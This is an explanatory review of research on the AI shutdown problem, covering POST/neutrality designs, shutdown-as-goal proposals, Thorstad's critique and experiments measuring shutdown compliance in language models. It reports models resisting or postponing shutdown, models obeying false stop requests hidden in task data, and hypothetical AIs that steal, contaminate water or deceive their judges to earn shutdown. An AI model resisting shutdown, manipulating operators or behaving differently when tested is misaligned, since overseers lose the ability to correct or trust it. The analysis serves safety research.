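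Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed having the AI look for an action that is still the best one given how likely that action makes a press of the shutdown button. In a simplified version of this rule, there may be no such action. In the asteroid case, each plan for the button changes the chance of a press in a way that makes the opposite plan look better. The full proposal uses causal reasoning to avoid this, but according to Arbital, it would probably lead the AI to treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

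Some simpler learning systems accept interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied Q-learning, in which an agent values each state by the best action it could take next. If people interrupt the agent in some state, it doesn't value that state less, because it still assumes that it will take the best action next time. SARSA, a similar method, learns from what actually happened, so the agent may come to avoid states in which people interrupt it. Programmers can correct this with a small change to how SARSA learns. But Arbital notes that these agents accept interruptions because they don't understand what an off switch does, and a more general AI probably would.

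Soares and colleagues conclude that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S can meet all five requirements.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The payment for shutdown has to be exactly right only if the AI can compare every possible outcome with every other. If such an AI is indifferent between a short run and a long one, the slightest improvement to the long run will make it prefer that one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is everything the AI does and encounters until it shuts down, and its length is the number of time steps this takes. An AI satisfies POST if

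- it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
- it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An AI prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

At the water plant, such an AI might prefer 30 days in state A to 30 days in state B, but have no preference between 30 days in A and 60 days in either state. Making the shorter or longer run much better or worse would not create a preference between them. Thornley thinks people commonly have smaller gaps of this kind in their preferences. For example, you might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either of them.

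Thornley argues that an AI like this need not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because no action in the real world fixes the length of a run for certain. An AI that resists might still shut down early, and one that doesn't might still run for a long time. Both actions can therefore lead to the same set of lengths, so the AI may prefer one to the other.

To work out what the AI prefers, Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds among outcomes if it has no preference between them. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. You wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an AI that has no preference among lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

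Suppose the plant's AI has wrongly learned to care only about how many perfect readings the display shows. It can let the engineers shut it down or use some of its effort to resist. The numbers below come from Thornley's example, in which the AI makes paperclips.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Perfect readings if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
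| Perfect readings if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Average number of readings | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised the average number of readings would resist shutdown. A neutral AI compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more reading whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. This holds even though the AI has the wrong goal, because the argument requires only that resisting leaves the AI with less of what it values.

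Thornley thinks resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy and computing power that the AI could use for its goal. But an AI might build something on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, so Thornley suggests having several buttons. An AI might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. It would then expect to achieve much more in a long run if it resisted, and neutrality would no longer determine which action it takes. Thornley expects such an AI to put very little effort into resisting, because success with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. But this depends on how the AI interprets its evidence, which the theorem does not specify.

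The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an AI will build only subagents that accept shutdown. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an AI to make a capable subagent is to copy itself, and that the copy would be neutral too. To make a subagent that wasn't neutral, the AI would probably have to run a training process, which people could watch for.

### What neutral agents do with their time

An AI that ignores its chances of shutting down can still plan ahead. Thornley adds further conditions, which imply that the AI adds up its expected utility at each possible run length without weighting the lengths by how likely its action makes them. Suppose the AI can earn 1 point now and nothing later, or nothing now and 3 points later. The first plan is worth 1 whether the run is short or long, for a total of 2. The second is worth 0 if the run is short and 3 if it is long, for a total of 3, so the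 AI chooses the second. Designers can also train the AI to give some lengths more weight than others. The AI can then act as if early shutdown is unlikely, while still acting as if it cannot change that likelihood.

This makes the AI reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an AI that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 by honest work or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will make another $100. People are 99% likely to shut it down before then if it steals, and 1% likely if it works honestly. On average, honest work brings in $100 and stealing brings in $3. The neutral AI steals anyway, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not the AI is shut down before the next step.

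Thornley replies that people can then shut the AI down and retrain it to care about the law. If they get its other goals wrong, they can try again as often as they need. This is an advantage over an AI that resists shutdown, but it works only if people notice the theft before the damage is permanent.

Neutral agents can also manage the news. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of hearing good news. After good news, it could earn $5 by running for the full time, but people would probably shut it down early, leaving it with $2. After bad news, it will run for the full time and earn $2. The AI can raise its average earnings in a full-length run from $2.50 to $3.33 if it builds a robot in advance that resists the AI's shutdown only after good news. Thornley points out that the robot would also cost something to build, and at a cost of $1 the AI would do better not to build it.

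Training an AI to satisfy POST requires less human judgement than training it never to resist shutdown. To train an AI not to resist, people have to decide whether it delayed shutdown by manipulating its users, which counts as resisting, or just by pleasing them, and that distinction depends on what people want. To train POST, they only have to define shutdown and measure how long each run lasts. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as receiving a specific signal. Being hit by a car then doesn't count as shutdown, so a neutral robot can still take care to avoid it.

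### Training an AI to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues train for POST by reducing an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before.

For example, suppose an agent plays two rounds, each worth 1 point, but the second is worth only half a point if it has the same length as the first. If the agent always chooses the same length, it scores 1.5. It could score 2 by alternating, but it can't remember which length it chose in the first round. If it chooses between two lengths at random with equal probability, it scores 1.75 on average, which is the best it can do.

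Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues that used this kind of reward in small grid worlds. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by

− Σ over lengths l of P(l) × log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the number of coins the agent collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

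These results show that the training method works in simple environments, but not that a more capable AI trained this way would allow shutdown at a real water plant. For that, the AI would also have to keep its lack of preference in unfamiliar situations and meet the other conditions of Thornley's proof.

Thorstad objects that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score while collecting fewer coins than it could. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. A neutral agent, which chooses each half the time, gets a perfect score if it collects every coin available in the run it chooses, but it averages only 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would always choose the long run and collect 100. The neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time even if the long run offered a million coins.

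He compares the agent's reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you're better off keeping the money. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley had already answered a similar comparison in 2025. The argument about taxes is bad because you would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral AI has no such preference between running for a long time and running for a short time, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. This is a good reply about whether the AI is rational. But Thorstad's objection is about performance, and the AI's users may care a lot about getting the 100 coins.

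The loss would probably take a different form at the plant. The agents in the grid worlds can fix the length of their run with certainty, so they pick a length at random. If Thornley is right that real actions never settle the length for certain, an AI at the plant would rarely have to pick at random. The loss would instead come from ignoring the risk of shutdown, as in the example where the AI gave up an average of $97.

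### Making shutdown the goal

The most direct way to stop an AI from resisting shutdown is to make shutdown its goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early design from 2016 by Martin and colleagues, with a "death" state that the agent can never leave. They showed how to build an agent that goes to this state as soon as it can, so it doesn't resist shutdown but also doesn't do any work.

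Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI only one final goal, which is to be shut down. To get useful work from it, people would have to keep the means of shutdown out of its reach and offer shutdown in return for the work. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this goal would also warn developers if the AI became capable enough to get around its restrictions, because it would then switch itself off.

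The main objection follows from the second theorem of Soares and colleagues. An AI that gains a lot from shutdown but can't press the button itself may do harm so that people will press it. Suppose the engineers promise to shut down the plant's AI after a month of good work, and the AI thinks they are 90% likely to keep their promise. It will contaminate the water if it thinks they would then be 99% likely to shut it down.

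Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection. The engineers could make good work a surer way for the AI to get shut down, for example by having an independent system shut it down automatically at the end of the month. They could also respond to threats by isolating the AI and leaving it on, but they would have to refuse to switch off a dangerous AI, and the AI would have to believe they would do so. At least the engineers could always stop the harm by giving the AI what it wants, which isn't true of an AI that wants to keep running.

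Someone also has to decide whether the AI has earned its shutdown. If the engineers press the button after a month of perfect figures, the AI can earn its shutdown by bringing about state D. It accepts shutdown without rating outcomes by human approval, but while it is working to earn shutdown, it has the same reason to deceive its judges as an AI that maximises their ratings. An automatic test of the water would help, but it would give the AI a reason to exploit any gaps in the test.

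### Is resistance likely enough to justify the cost?

Thorstad questions whether these designs are needed. He argues that important premises are missing from the best-known arguments that it is hard to build a capable AI that will shut down when asked, in situations where its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He does not claim to show that building such an AI is easy.

One argument is that staying on helps with almost any goal, so almost any AI will try to stay on. Thorstad replies that an AI may have many goals at once. If one of them is to respect what people want, that goal may outweigh the benefit of staying on. A catastrophe would also prevent the AI from achieving many of the goals it might have. Anyone making the argument would still have to show that the AI cares little about human welfare or that its other goals would outweigh that concern.

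A theorem that Thornley published in 2024 shows that, under six conditions, an AI that expects to do better by its own standards if it stays on will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad points out that in the theorem nobody has asked the AI to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An urgent request from a person also gives an AI evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster. An AI that cares about people's wishes would have a further reason to obey.

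This reply works only if the request gives the AI evidence that bears on its goal. If the plant's AI has a goal that concerns only the display, a warning about bacteria gives it no reason to stop. Thornley gives four reasons why developers might end up with an AI like this. They might reward the wrong behaviour, the AI might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, they can't reliably check what it has learned, and it might start working against them partway through training. Thorstad accepts that AI systems won't always do what we want, but he thinks an AI that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning is a much more extreme case.

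Thorstad also examines a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about situations an AI never met in training. They assume the AI is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown in the new situation, there is another that favours some state to which the AI can keep returning. The more such states there are, the less likely the AI is to choose shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these functions are equally likely. An AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. In the same way, an AI that has learned to obey some requests to stop will probably obey others.

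Thorstad makes a good case that the theorems don't establish how likely resistance is. But developers can have reason to want some protection against resistance even if they don't think it likely. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an AI the right goals and also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Whether POST is worth using depends on how often those two attempts fail and how much POST reduces performance, and there is no reliable estimate of either.

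### How experiments measure shutdown

Thorstad reports figures from an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that gives some direct evidence about language models. While working through a list of mathematics problems, thirteen models learned that starting their next task would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When they were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instructions made clear that shutdown came before the task, and 2% when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

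Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about catastrophes. The study used one kind of task, in which continuing did no harm, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them.

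These results suggest that many of the models were trying to finish their assigned task and weren't sure which instruction took priority. This is still a practical problem, because an engineer in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. They inserted a shutdown request partway through records of AI systems working on software tasks, then observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for the request's digital signature to be checked to see whether the trusted operator had sent it. They counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or carried on with the task.

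The 63,000 tests combined seven models, 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six versions of the request and ten positions in each record. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which are both benchmarks. They failed in 1.4% of tests on SWE-chat, which consists of recorded sessions with real developers.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In another experiment, they hid a false request to stop in files or other data the model had to read for its task. The model was supposed to ignore the request. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

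| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

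When models had no way to check who sent a shutdown request, those that obeyed genuine requests tended to obey false ones too, so a model that rarely disobeys is not always safe. If the plant's AI stopped whenever it read "shut down", anyone who could add a line to its maintenance records could cut off the town's disinfectant.

The signature check doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The wording of the request also mattered. Qwen failed to comply with a plain request to stop in 18.2% of SWE-chat tests, three times its overall rate there.

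The figures also depend on how the researchers define shutdown. A model counts as having shut down if its last action is to choose the option to stop, but Biyani and colleagues note that this doesn't show that its process has ended for good. The definition can also make a model look less compliant than it is. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat that they classified by stated reason, the model agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the option to postpone.

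A model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for the tests based on SWE-chat. Records of real use scored 0.81, so the two models rated the SWE-chat tests about as likely to be evaluations as they rated real use. These estimates don't measure whether the tested models themselves suspected a test.

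The experiment's most important limit is that the shutdown request always arrives, so it tests the first of the five requirements but not the second. A model that manipulated its operator into never making a request would count as fully compliant. The experiment also covers only goals given in the models' instructions. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

### Deciding when to press the button

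In all three designs, someone other than the AI decides whether to shut it down. If the engineers see only the display in state D, they will never press the button, and the town will keep drinking contaminated water even if the plant's AI is perfectly neutral about shutdown.

The engineers can also press the button too soon. If a faulty laboratory test leads them to shut the plant down in state A, the AI will accept the shutdown, and the town may lose clean water for no reason. The AI might have had better information than the engineers, but none of these designs gives it a reason to argue.

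Deciding when to press the button is easier than rating every state the AI might bring about, because the engineers don't have to say whether A is better than B, or by how much. They do need a reliable way to tell that something has gone badly wrong, such as an independent test of the water, while switching the AI off can still help. They also need to decide who may order a shutdown and what evidence is enough.
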